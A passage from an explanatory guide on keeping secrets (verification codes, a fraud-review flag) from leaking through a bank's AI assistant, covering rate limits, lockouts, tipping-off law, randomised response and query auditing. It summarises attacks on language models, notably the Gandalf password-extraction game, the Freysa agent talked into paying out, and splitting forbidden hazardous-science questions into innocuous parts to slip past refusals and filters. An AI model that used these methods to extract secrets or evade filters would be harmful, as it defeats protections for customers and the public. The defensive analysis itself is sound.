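The account's owner received no warning during these attempts. Oasis reported the flaw in June 2024, and Microsoft deployed a temporary fix in early July and a permanent one in October. The permanent fix added a much stricter limit that begins after an undisclosed number of failures and lasts about half a day. According to SC Media's *Critical AuthQuake bug lets attackers bypass Microsoft MFA*, Microsoft had seen no evidence that anyone had used the method against its customers.

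Hason recommends sending the owner an email when someone enters a wrong second code. Alerts about wrong passwords would mostly be noise, but a person who reaches the second step already has the right password. The bank's assistant could do the same for the code that protects a phone number.

### What to count

The bank can keep several counts at once, because an attacker who avoids one may still trigger another.

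| The bank counts failures for | This limits | An attacker can get around it by |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | Repeated guesses in one chat | Opening another chat |
| Each source, such as an internet address | One computer guessing at many accounts | Using many addresses |
| Each code | Guesses at one code from any source | Waiting for the next code |
| Each customer account under attack | Guesses at one customer's codes over time | Trying a few guesses on many accounts |
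| The whole service | A few guesses on each of many accounts | Guessing slowly enough to blend in |

The count for each customer account is the most important because it makes δ meaningful. It has to cover attempts against the account the attacker wants to enter, not attempts from the account the attacker is using. Counting by source is a weak substitute. The security company Casco's blog post *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits* cites an attack that made 107.9 million login attempts from 91.3 million internet addresses. Each address made about 1.2 attempts on average, so almost any limit per address would have let the attack through. A strict limit per address can also block honest customers who share an address in an office or hotel.

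All the places that accept a code must share one count of attempts. Bonneau and colleagues found that cash machines and shop payments used separate counters for the same PIN, so a thief who could use both usually had six guesses instead of three. A bank that accepts the same code in its chat assistant, its app and its telephone service would triple the limit if each kept its own count. Using one secret for several accounts causes a similar problem. Among survey respondents with more than one payment card, 34% used the same PIN for all of them, so a thief could spread guesses across the cards.

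NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US rules for login systems, do not allow a service to reset its count of consecutive failures when it sends a new code to a customer's phone. The customer must use the code within ten minutes, and the service may accept it only once. The previous edition set an upper limit of 100 failures, which ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) cites. At that limit, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code.

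A limit on consecutive failures has the same weakness as the banks' alarm for failed PIN guesses, because the owner's logins reset the count. If the limit is 100 and the owner logs in every day, an attacker can make 99 guesses between logins. That is about 36,000 guesses a year, which gives a 3.5% chance of success against codes that keep changing. The bank can fix this by having a successful login clear only the failures from the same device.

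A count for the whole service works better as an alarm than as a hard limit. If the bank normally sees 5,000 wrong codes a day and then sees 50,000, it can ask for an additional check before accepting any more codes, even if it doesn't know which failures belong to the attacker. Linking related attempts across accounts is harder and requires query auditing.

### Delays, lockouts and prices

A delay after each failure limits how fast an attacker can guess. Suppose the delay is one second after the first failure and doubles each time. A customer who gets the code wrong five times waits a total of 31 seconds, while an attacker can make only 25 guesses in the first year. The delay must apply to the whole account, or the attacker can avoid it by guessing in parallel.

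But the owner has to wait too. After 20 failures, the next delay is six days, which is effectively a lockout. If the bank caps the delay at one hour, the attacker gets about 8,800 guesses a year, or a 0.9% chance of guessing the secret. To keep the attacker to 100 guesses a year, each delay would have to last more than three and a half days.

Temporary lockouts have the same problem, because the guesses allowed each hour or day add up. An older checklist for web applications, OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, permits up to 100 failed attempts per hour on one account. That limit is reasonable for a good password, but it allows 876,000 guesses a year, which gives an attacker a 58% chance of guessing a six-digit code if the codes keep changing. A bank that sets an hourly limit should therefore also set a yearly one.

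Expiry does little against guessing, as the Microsoft case shows. A permanent lockout gives the strongest guarantee because the attacker's total number of guesses can never exceed the limit. A locked-out owner needs another way to prove their identity, such as visiting a branch, and the attacker may try that route next.

The bank could also charge for guesses. If breaking into an account is worth 10,000 dollars, one blind guess at a random six-digit code is worth one cent on average, so a fee of two cents per guess would make guessing unprofitable. The bank could make the first few attempts free and raise the fee after that, so most honest customers would never pay. A fee does not deter someone who pays with stolen cards or wants to harm one particular person. The fee also has to be much higher if guesses are more likely to succeed. With PINs like those of the iPhone users, a first guess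 of 1234 would be worth 430 dollars.

Charging for each attempt protects a secret inside a model even less. If the model reveals the code in 1% of conversations, each conversation is worth 100 dollars to the attacker, which is more than the bank could charge a customer for asking a question. In the 2024 Freysa contest, players paid a rising fee for each message to an AI agent instructed never to hand over its prize money. Part of each fee went into the prize, so the reward grew along with the fee, and one player eventually persuaded the agent to pay out.

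### When an attacker locks out the owner

The strongest objection to a strict limit is that anyone can use it to lock a customer out. If five wrong codes lock an account, an attacker needs only five messages to lock it. At the speed of the Microsoft attack, locking a million accounts would take a little over eight hours. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a US government security requirement, notes that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk.

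A user of ARIN, the organisation that assigns internet addresses in North America, made the same objection in 2020. ARIN locked accounts after five failures. The user suggested raising the limit closer to 100 and adding growing delays or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so the higher limit may be acceptable. But it would hardly deter someone determined to lock accounts, because a script can send 100 wrong codes almost as easily as five. CAPTCHAs have also become less effective as AI systems have improved.

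The bank can also reserve some attempts for the owner. Suppose it allows 100 failures in total but keeps 20 for devices the owner has logged in from before. An attacker on an unknown device can use up the other 80, but the owner can still log in from a known device. The overall risk stays at 1 in 10,000 because the total hasn't changed. Reserving attempts doesn't help if the owner has lost the phone or computer, which is one of the most likely reasons for wanting to change a phone number.

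Requiring another check before accepting a code also helps. In the Microsoft attack, only someone with the correct password could reach the second step. If the bank accepts codes only after a normal login, a stranger with a list of account numbers can't use up anyone's attempts. This moves some of the problem to the password step, which needs its own limit, but a long password remains safe after many more failed guesses than a six-digit code.

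Finally, if too many codes fail, the bank can have the assistant refuse to change the phone number but continue to answer questions about bills. Waiting a day to change a number is a minor inconvenience for most customers, but locking the entire account could stop them from paying their rent.

### Ending a conversation after suspicious messages

If the model itself holds the secret, a limit on wrong codes isn't enough. The bank could also count messages that a filter flags as suspicious and end the conversation after a few of them.

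In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with data from the password game Gandalf. They ran a randomised version in October and November 2024, in which 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. A session was one player's attempts at one level. The team randomly gave each player GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4, and also assigned the model one of three jobs: general chat, summarising texts, or chat about a single topic.

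The model had the password in its system prompt at every level. Three intermediate levels, in random order, each tested a different defence. One used a text filter, another used a second call to the same model to check the conversation, and the third used a long instruction with examples of common tricks. The final level combined all three defences. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% of the players who reached it in general chat beat it, compared with 6.3% in summarising and 6.4% in single-topic chat.

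These figures probably make the combined defence look stronger than it was. They match the number of players who beat the final level divided by the number who passed all the intermediate ones, and the second number would include people who qualified and then barely tried. The paper's per-session success rates for the combined defence range from 0% to 42% depending on the model and its job, with seven of the nine between 12% and 25%. Few players got that far, so the individual rates are uncertain.

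Pfister and colleagues use two main measures to compare defences. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds. The session completion rate is the share of honest users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A defence that blocks every message scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so a builder has to look at both.

Both measures leave something out. The first counts a player who gets bored and leaves as a failed attacker, but a script would keep going. In general chat with GPT-4, the players who beat the combined defence needed 87 prompts on average, which a program could easily send. The completion rate misses answers that the defence makes worse but doesn't block. With the long instruction, GPT-4's typical answer to a harmless question was about 15% shorter than with no defence.

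To test a limit on flagged messages, the team took successful sessions in which the winning prompt had passed all three defences. They ran every prompt from those sessions through the defences again. Ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks. Most players had needed several tries to find a prompt that worked, and the combined defence flagged many of the failed ones.

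How often the defence blocks honest users depends heavily on what they write about. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of 1,000 ordinary prompts and 26% of 60 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers and spelling. Assuming that each message has the same independent chance of a false alarm, Pfister and colleagues calculated that a limit of three blocked messages would end fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary ten-message conversations, but about half of those in which every message resembles an attack. A bank customer who has lost a code and keeps asking about it could easily send messages like these.

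The best limit therefore depends on how the builder weighs security against lost conversations. A limit of two scored best on the borderline prompts when the team gave attacker failure a weight of 60% and session completion 40%. A builder would have to repeat the calculation with messages from its own customers.

The 75% figure may not apply to current systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers work for Lakera, a company that sells defences of this kind. There was also no rule ending the session at a third flagged prompt. If players had known of such a rule, they might have started more cautiously or tested their ideas elsewhere.

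An attacker can also reset the count to zero by starting a new session or opening a new account. They can then put a prompt that worked before into the first message of the new session, before the filter has flagged anything. The bank can make this harder by counting attempts per verified customer instead of per conversation, since opening another bank account takes much longer than opening another chat. This doesn't stop an attacker who has already found a working prompt on a private copy of the assistant and needs to send the bank only one message.

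## Hide a fact that has only two values

None of these limits protects the fraud flag, and even a limit of one question would not. A blind guess is right at least half the time, and one revealing reply is enough to give away the flag's value.

### Compare with what the attacker already believed

Suppose 2% of accounts are flagged for review and customers know it. Someone who says "not flagged" about every account is right 98% of the time without asking anything, so a 98% success rate is no evidence of a leak. A reply leaks information to the extent that it moves the customer's belief away from the prior belief, which here is a 2% chance that the account is flagged.

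A 2% chance that an account is flagged means odds of 1 to 49. A reply multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that reply on a flagged account divided by the chance of getting it on an unflagged one. If the assistant answers unusually slowly on 73.5% of flagged accounts and 1% of unflagged ones, the ratio for a slow answer is 73.5. One slow answer then raises the odds to 73.5 to 49, or 1.5 to 1, which takes the customer's belief that the account is flagged from 2% to 60%.

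An average over all customers would hide this. Someone who guesses "flagged" after a slow answer and "not flagged" otherwise is right 98.5% of the time, barely more often than before seeing the answer. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) uses the one-try measure of leakage, which compares these two success rates and here gives only 0.007 bits. For a rare flag, the builder should therefore also report the likelihood ratio of the most revealing reply.

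### Give every customer the same reply

If a reply is equally likely whatever the flag's value, its ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 2%, however often the customer asks. The bank can achieve this with a program that never reads the flag and answers every question about reviews with the same sentence, such as "I can't tell you whether any particular account is under review."

Public authorities call this practice "neither confirm nor deny". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains it in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, its guidance on freedom-of-information requests. In one case, a man asked the UK's welfare department about surveillance he said it had carried out on him. The department replied that it held some information but wouldn't release it. A tribunal found that the department should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any, because admitting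 that it held some was already a disclosure.

The practice also has to cover cases where the true answer is harmless. If the assistant tells unflagged customers "no" and declines to answer the rest, declining means "yes". Occasional reassurance does damage too:

| Unflagged customers who hear "no" | Belief of a customer who gets the standard refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 4% |
| 99% | 67% |
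| All | 100% |

The same thing happens over time. A customer who was told "no" last month and is refused an answer today will suspect that something has changed. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017) makes this point about repeated requests for information. A customer who asks every week could work out roughly when the review began.

The bank's assistant can still answer some questions about fraud, such as how reviews work in general. The ICO notes that a broad request, such as one for all complaints about banks, is unlikely to need the standard refusal, whereas a request about one branch in one month may. The ICO also recommends publishing a policy on when the refusal applies, which would let a worried customer see that everyone who asks gets the same answer.

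A customer who already suspects a review can still learn from an official answer. In another of the ICO's cases, a television documentary had reported the Security Service's interest in a political party, but the tribunal held that confirmation from the police would still add information. An official "yes" has a much higher likelihood ratio than a rumour.

### Sign-in pages

Whether an email address has an account with a service is also a secret with only two values. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends that a failed login produce the same message whether the password is wrong, the account is locked or the account doesn't exist. For password recovery, it suggests the message "If that email address is in our database, we will send you an email".

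The page then looks the same to everyone, and the useful part of the answer goes to an inbox that only the address's owner should be able to read. This method doesn't work for the fraud flag, because the inbox belongs to the person the bank wants to hide the flag from.

Replies with identical wording can still reveal whether an account exists. OWASP warns that a server may show the same page but send different status codes, the numbers that tell a browser whether a request succeeded. Response times can also differ if the program hashes the password only when the account exists, so OWASP recommends hashing in both cases. It also acknowledges that vague messages confuse honest users, some of whom may give up, and leaves developers to decide whether to use them based on how critical the application is.

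### The law on tipping off

A bank may also have a legal duty to hide the flag. When a bank suspects money laundering, it has to report the customer to the authorities, and telling the customer about the report can be a crime known as tipping off. Not every fraud review leads to such a report, but the assistant can't safely confirm even the reviews that don't, for the reason the table shows.

In the UK, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, headed *Tipping off*, makes it an offence to disclose that someone has made such a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered. The offence applies only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation and the information came from business in the regulated sector, which includes banks. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

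In *R v William Osmond* (2026), a solicitor learned that the Serious Fraud Office was looking into a client's £4 million property loan and telephoned the client the next day. The Court of Appeal explained that the likelihood of prejudice must be judged as of the time of the disclosure, and that prosecutors needn't prove actual harm. The trial judge ruled that revealing the inquiry into this transaction could be an offence even though the client may well have known about a wider, well-publicised investigation. According to the Law Gazette, this was the first case about that part of section 333A to reach the Court of Appeal.

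The defendant must also have known or suspected that the disclosure was likely to cause prejudice. A bank that had no idea its assistant was leaking might rely on this, but the argument would presumably be much weaker after a test found the leak.

Other jurisdictions set different limits on disclosure. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), part of a regulation that applies from July 2027, forbids banks from telling customers that their transactions "are being or have been assessed" for suspicion, so the ban starts before any report exists. In Australia, *Tipping off*, guidance from the anti-money-laundering regulator AUSTRAC, describes an offence that took effect on 31 March 2025. The offence covers disclosures that would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation, even if nobody knows whether one has begun.

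### When the bank's behaviour gives the flag away

A uniform answer does not hide the flag if the bank treats flagged customers differently. The bank may ask them for identification again, delay a payment, or refuse a higher card limit, or its assistant may become oddly formal. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* advises solicitors who have reported a client to consider whether and how to change the way they deal with that client.

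Sometimes the investigation requires a step the customer can see. AUSTRAC gives the example of a customer who suddenly receives many small deposits and withdraws large amounts of cash. The bank phones him and says, truthfully, that it has to follow up on any significant change in account activity. AUSTRAC doesn't regard this as tipping off. It recommends giving customers genuine reasons that don't mention suspicion, and using standard forms and scripts.

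How well such a reason hides the flag depends on how many unflagged customers hear it too. Suppose every flagged customer gets an extra identity check each month, and the bank also checks a random share of the others, drawing a new sample every month:

| Unflagged customers checked each month | Belief after one check | Belief after checks in two successive months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
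| 5% | 29% | 89% |
| 20% | 9% | 34% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

In the 5% row, a bank with a million customers makes 49,000 unnecessary checks a month, and two checks in a row are still almost enough to show that a customer is flagged. The same number of checks hides the flag better if the bank keeps the same unflagged customers in the sample for about as long as a real review lasts, because a second check then reveals little more than the first.

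International rules allow for cases where no cover is good enough. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean regional body's copy of a global anti-money-laundering standard, lets a bank skip the usual identity checks and file a report instead if it reasonably believes the checks would tip off the customer.

The bank can't always skip the visible step. If it has to stop a flagged customer's transfer, the customer will see that the money hasn't arrived. Suppose technical faults stop one in 1,000 transfers on unflagged accounts. A single stopped transfer then raises the customer's belief that the account is flagged from 2% to 95%, however carefully the assistant words the explanation. The bank can postpone the step or apply it to more unflagged customers, but any action that depends on the flag and that the customer can see reveals at least some information about the flag.

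### Lying at random

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed another way to hide a yes-or-no fact, so that people would answer embarrassing survey questions honestly. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It lands on "I belong to the group" with a known probability, and otherwise on "I don't belong to the group". The respondent says only whether that statement is true, so the interviewer never learns which statement the answer refers to.

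Suppose a program answers questions about the fraud flag in the same way, truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely for a flagged account as for an unflagged one, so it multiplies the odds that the account is flagged by 3. This raises an initial estimate of 50% to 75%, but an initial estimate of 2% to only 5.8%.

Differential privacy turns this ratio into a general measure. For a single flag, a randomised program is ε-differentially private if no reply is more than e^ε times as likely under one value as under the other. Here e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. The measure doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows, because it limits the factor by which the odds can change and not the belief itself. Alvim and colleagues prove that it also limits the improvement in the attacker's best guess. For one flag, the chance of being right can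 grow by a factor of at most

2e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With e^ε = 3 the factor is 1.5, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2, for a blind guess, to 3/4. But a small improvement in the average guess doesn't guarantee differential privacy. The slow answers described earlier improved the average guess by half a percentage point, but their likelihood ratio was 73.5.

The guarantee weakens with each new random draw. Four fresh answers of "yes" multiply the odds that a customer is flagged by 3^4, or 81, which raises the probability from 2% to 62%. The majority of five fresh answers matches the flag 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 matches it 99.7% of the time.

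The remedy is to draw the answer once, store it and repeat it every time, so that its chance of being true stays at 75%. The program has to store the answer with the flag, not with the question. If it kept one answer for "Is my account under review?" and drew another for "Is anyone investigating my account?", a customer could collect 25 fresh answers by wording the question 25 ways. A negated question has to get the opposite of the stored answer, and the app and the telephone service have to use the same stored answer.

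If the program draws a new answer only when the flag changes, a customer whose answer switches from "no" to "yes" knows that the flag has changed. To avoid this, the program can draw new answers on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, and keep the old answer until the next draw even if the flag changes. Each draw gives the customer another fresh answer, but on a yearly schedule, collecting 25 would take 25 years.

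For the bank, randomised response and always answering "no" are both worse than the standard refusal, which leaves the odds unchanged and involves no lies. With a million customers, randomised response would falsely tell 245,000 people that they were under review and 5,000 that they weren't. It would also correctly tell 15,000 flagged customers "yes", and a court might still consider that tipping off, despite the random draw. Always answering "no" would hide the flag completely and mislead only 20,000 customers, but once people knew about the policy, a "no" would reassure nobody. If the assistant lies about reviews, customers may also stop believing what it tells them about their bills.

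Random lies make more sense when someone needs a total rather than individual answers. If a share λ of the answers is "yes", the estimated share of flagged accounts is 2λ − 1/2, so 26% "yes" answers gives an estimate of 2%. The estimate is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 accounts and 0.09 with a million. An auditor could check the overall rate of reviews this way without learning much about any one customer.

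### Can language-model agents keep such facts to themselves?

Recent tests suggest that agents often reveal the private facts they hold. *ConVerse* (2025) tested agents that plan things such as trips for a user while talking to other agents, some of whose requests are attacks. An attack succeeded if the private text it sought appeared in the agent's messages. GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, at 84.68%, and also planned well. Claude Sonnet 4.0 leaked private facts related to the task in 78–83% of attacks and unrelated ones in 58–72%. The explanation in *ConVerse* is that a model which is better at tailoring a plan to its user is also easier to persuade that a private detail is relevant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 are more than a year old, but this explanation would apply to newer models.

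*Loose Lips* (2026) shows that a short test can mislead. Two agents converse for a stated purpose, and a separate check lists which personal attributes their messages reveal. With one version of the prompt, the leakage rate of a small model labelled Q-4B rose from 15.8% after one round to 49.5% after six. With another version, it rose from 18.9% to only 28.0%. A builder who tested a single round would have chosen the prompt that leaked more over six.

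The audit in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) is closer to what a determined customer would do. A language model plays a role and has a limited number of turns to extract the value of one attribute that the agent must not disclose. It adapts each message to the agent's last answer and tries to get around refusals.

All of this mostly concerns what agents say outright, but an agent's behavior can also reveal a flag. *NeuroFilter* (2026) defines a violation as revealing an attribute's value to someone whose role doesn't permit it. That definition suits the flag, which a fraud investigator may see but the customer may not. However, a test that checks only the agent's text for the value will pass an assistant that is evasive with flagged customers and talkative with the rest. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) addresses attackers who watch what an agent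 does.

Withholding the attribute from the agent avoids both kinds of leak in its text. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this in *AirGapAgent* (2024). A separate model, which never sees the outsider's messages, first selects the facts that the user's task requires, and the agent in the conversation receives only those. A single manipulative message cut an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent's protection of user data from 94% to 45%, while the agent with the restricted data stayed at 97%. Gemini Ultra is out of date, but the method doesn't depend on the conversational model's ability to keep secrets. However, if the first model wrongly passes on a fact, that fact is as exposed as before.

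The bank doesn't need a model to make that selection for the fraud flag. A program can remove the field from every record, including those of unflagged accounts. If unflagged records contained "review: none" and only flagged records lacked the field, the model could tell which accounts were flagged, and the customer could find out by asking a few questions.

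## Audit the history of questions

Removing the fraud flag from every record works as long as nobody needs information about reviews. Suppose the bank also runs an assistant for branch managers, who are allowed to know how many accounts are under review but not which ones. A manager asks how many of a branch's 500 accounts are under review and gets 11. The manager then asks for the same count without one customer's account and gets 10. Either count alone reveals almost nothing about that customer, but together they show that the customer's account is under review.

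In query auditing, the guard examines each new question together with the earlier questions and replies, and refuses to answer if the combination would reveal too much. Auditing is meant for guards that answer many different questions about the same secret. The code checker doesn't need it, because each "not accepted" rules out one code, and a count of failed guesses already tracks how many have been ruled out.

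### Keep track of what is still possible

Suppose a bank's assistant gives hints to customers who half remember their six-digit code, such as whether it is above 500,000, though offering this would be unwise. An auditing program starts with a list of all one million possible codes. Before each reply, it checks how many codes would remain and refuses to answer if the number would fall below a limit. After each reply, it deletes the codes that the reply rules out. With a limit of 100, the program can answer thirteen questions that each halve the list, leaving about 122 codes. It refuses a fourteenth because only about 61 would remain.

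The limit has to fit the number of guesses the bank allows. Five guesses among 100 equally likely candidates succeed 5% of the time. To keep the risk at 1 in 10,000, the program would have to leave at least 50,000 candidates, so it could answer only four questions that each halve the number of candidates. If customers choose their own codes, the program has to add up the probabilities of the most likely remaining candidates instead of counting how many candidates remain.

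For a single fraud flag, the list has only two entries. Any answer that removes one of them reveals the flag, so even with auditing, the program must give the standard refusal to any direct question about it.

In his lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes two kinds of auditing. Offline auditing checks whether a finished series of questions and answers revealed anything forbidden. Online auditing decides whether to answer each question as it arrives. Only online auditing can prevent a leak, but the attacker can observe its refusals.

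### Why a refusal can be an answer

The obvious online rule, to refuse whenever the true answer would leave fewer than 100 codes, leaks information through its refusals. An attacker might ask whether the code is in a certain set of 50. If it isn't, the guard answers "no", which leaves 999,950 codes. If it is, the guard refuses, because "yes" would leave only 50. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore read the refusal as "yes".

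The attacker can usually find the entire code this way. Ten halving questions, all of which the guard answers, leave about 977 candidates. The attacker sets 100 of these aside and asks about the others in nine groups of up to 99. If the code is in one of the groups, the guard refuses to answer the question about that group. The attacker then asks about half of the group, then half of what is left, and so on, and the guard says "no" or refuses each time. At most seven such questions identify the code.

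The attack takes at most 26 questions and succeeds about 90% of the time. It fails only if the code is one of the 100 that the attacker set aside. The attacker never asks about those, so the guard's own list never falls below its limit, and the guard has no sign that anything is wrong. Adding each refusal to the records doesn't solve the problem. After refusing the question about 50 codes, the guard would correctly narrow its list to 50 codes, but the attacker would already have done the same.

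Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim studied this problem for databases in *Denials leak information* (2013). In an example Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a database holds three numbers, which may be fractions, and a leak occurs if someone learns any of them exactly. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, which determines none of them. The user then asks for the largest, and the database refuses.

The largest number can't be less than 5, because the three numbers add up to 15. If it were more than 5, say 6, the answer would be harmless, because the user wouldn't know which of the three was 6. Only an answer of exactly 5 would reveal a number, because all three would then have to be 5. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, provided the user knows the database's rule and the database refuses only when the true answer would cause a leak.

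Shmatikov's slides also include an example in which a refusal and a later answer together leak the secret. The numbers now lie between 0 and 100, and the database must keep users from narrowing any number to a range of width one. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the database refuses. The refusal implies that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the database answers 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. A database that didn't take its earlier refusal into account would give that answer.

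### Decide without looking at the secret

Simulatable auditing avoids these leaks. The guard decides whether to answer using only the question and the past replies, not the secret. Anyone with the same information could apply the same rule and predict the decision, so the decision reveals nothing new. The guard checks every answer that is still possible and refuses if any would breach the limit.

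For the question about 50 codes, "yes" is possible and would leave too few candidates. The guard therefore refuses whether or not the code is in the set:

| Rule | Code is in the set of 50 | Code is not in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the true answer leaves fewer than 100 codes | Refuses | Answers "no" |
| Refuse if any possible answer leaves fewer than 100 codes | Refuses | Refuses |

In the database example, once the user knows that the sum is 15, the largest value could be 5. The database now refuses to give the maximum for any three numbers with that sum, so a refusal doesn't show that the numbers are 5, 5 and 5. A builder can also run the decision in a program that has no access to the secret, so the wording and timing of a refusal can't depend on it.

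The drawback is that the guard refuses many questions whose true answers would be harmless. Of the million possible codes, 999,950 are outside the set of 50, and the guard refuses in all of those cases because of the other 50.

For fraud flags, the strict rule would refuse every total. Shmatikov points out that a count of yes-or-no values can always reveal all of them, because it might come out at zero or the maximum. If the number of accounts under review at a branch is zero, anyone who gets that count learns that no customer there is flagged. Before any questions have been answered, zero is always a possible count, so a strict guard can't answer even the first question.

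The guard can relax the rule by weighting each possible answer by its probability, given the past replies, and refusing only if the chance of a leak exceeds a small limit. If each of 500 accounts independently has a 2% chance of being under review, the chance of a total of zero is about 1 in 24,000, and a bank might accept that risk. The decision still doesn't depend on the real flags. The manager's second question fails even the relaxed test because, after the first total, every possible answer reveals the remaining customer's flag.

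But the relaxed rule also blocks some ordinary work. If one new customer joins the branch and no other flag changes, subtracting the old total from a new one would reveal the newcomer's flag. The bank may therefore have to wait until enough accounts have changed before publishing a new total.

### How much computation it takes

The list of candidates for a six-digit code takes 125 kilobytes at one bit per code, and a program can check a new question against all million candidates in a fraction of a second. Auditing totals over many flags is much harder because n accounts have 2^n possible lists of flags, which is about a trillion for 40 accounts.

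Ordinary algebra offers a shortcut, but it can miss leaks. In an example adapted from Shmatikov's slides, the assistant has given three totals for four accounts:

- Exactly one of accounts A, B and C is under review.
- Exactly one of B and D is.
- Exactly one of A and D is.

The three totals reveal all four flags, because each flag is either 0 or 1. If D were not under review, both A and B would have to be, which contradicts the first total. So D is under review, A and B aren't, and C is. An algebraic check that allowed the values to be any numbers would miss this leak, because the equations would then have infinitely many solutions.

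In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan studied how hard it is to find such leaks in general. Deciding whether a set of totals determines any yes-or-no value is coNP-complete, according to the account of their result in Jonsson and Krokhin's *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008). In the worst case, all known methods for such problems take time that grows exponentially with the number of values, and most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists. Jonsson and Krokhin also studied whether answers narrow a value to at most K possibilities, which is the kind of limit the code example uses, and identified the kinds of question for which a fast method exists.

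The worst case may not be typical, and a program may handle most real series of questions quickly. A guard can also use a faster test that sometimes refuses unnecessarily. Shmatikov gives one that checks whether every account, under review or not, has a partner with the opposite flag that appears in exactly the same totals. If so, swapping the two partners' flags would leave every total unchanged, so the totals determine no flag. But this test uses the real flags, so its refusals can leak information, as the obvious rule's refusals can.

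More simply, the bank could fix the groups in advance, for example one total for each branch, and refuse all other combinations. No account is then in two totals, so nobody can isolate an account by subtracting one total from another. Database designers have continued to look for less restrictive methods. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes one for users who mix sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

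### What changes with free text

When an assistant writes free text, nobody can list exactly which codes remain possible, because it is unclear which ones a paragraph rules out. A trained decoder gives only a lower bound on what the text reveals, so a guard that relies on one may answer when it should refuse. The bank can avoid this problem by having the model convert each question into one of a few fixed forms, such as "is the code above X?", which a program then audits and answers.

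That isn't possible for a general assistant that must withhold information about a subject rather than a number. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can get around such an assistant's refusals. The attacker uses a small model to split a forbidden question into innocuous parts and sends them to a larger model, which can answer them without writing anything forbidden. The small model can choose later parts based on earlier replies, and it combines the replies into an answer to the original question.

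They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A filter model checked everything that went into and came out of the larger model. For each question, the researchers measured the small model's belief in the correct answer before the attack, p, and after it, p′, and defined the leakage as

p′ log(p′/p).

The factor p′ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up confident. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% is ninefold, and so is a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, but only the first leaves the attacker with a usable answer.

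| Small model and subject | Leakage from split questions | Leakage from a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The jailbreak automatically keeps rewording the forbidden question until the model answers it. The difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. Splitting the question also triggered the filter less often than the jailbreak did. With Mistral and biology, the filter raised 0.34 alarms per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, and a typical attack had about six exchanges. These models are old, but splitting the question relies on questions that a model has good reason to answer, so a newer model's better refusals wouldn't necessarily stop it.

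### Limiting leakage by answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues propose information censorship as a safety standard. A system meets it if the expected leakage about forbidden answers over k exchanges is at most ε, for any questions the attacker asks and any starting beliefs from a given set.

Limiting the leakage of each reply to ε doesn't guarantee that k replies together leak at most kε. Their theorem adds a term for the dependence between replies. In the branch manager example, if 2% of accounts are under review, the total over 500 accounts leaks about 0.001 bits about one particular customer, and the total over the other 499 leaks nothing about that customer. Together the two totals leak 0.14 bits, which is all the uncertainty about that customer, so a guard that added up the leakage of single replies would miss nearly all of it.

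One proposed mechanism for meeting the standard is inspired by randomised response. The guard sends the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends a safe text, such as an empty message. It sets t to the permitted leakage per reply divided by the most that any reply could leak, capped at 1. The choice is random, so an empty message reveals nothing about the forbidden answer.

Replies become less useful to honest users in the same proportion. If one reply could leak 2 bits and the provider allows 0.1, t is 5%, so 19 of 20 replies are empty. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that meets the standard, a user can learn a lot from a reply only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants, or if the reply would make the attacker more confident in a permitted answer.

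The mechanism is a poor fit for short secrets. Suppose a model might print the six-digit code, and the guard allows 0.1 bits of leakage per reply. The code has 19.9 bits, so t, the chance that the guard releases a reply, is about 0.5%. An honest customer would almost never get a reply, but an attacker who can make the model print the code would still have a 0.5% chance of receiving it on the first attempt and about a 40% chance within 100 attempts. The standard limits average leakage, so it permits a rare leak of the entire secret. The builder would also need to know the most any reply could leak, which nobody can calculate for free text.

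### Recognise related questions

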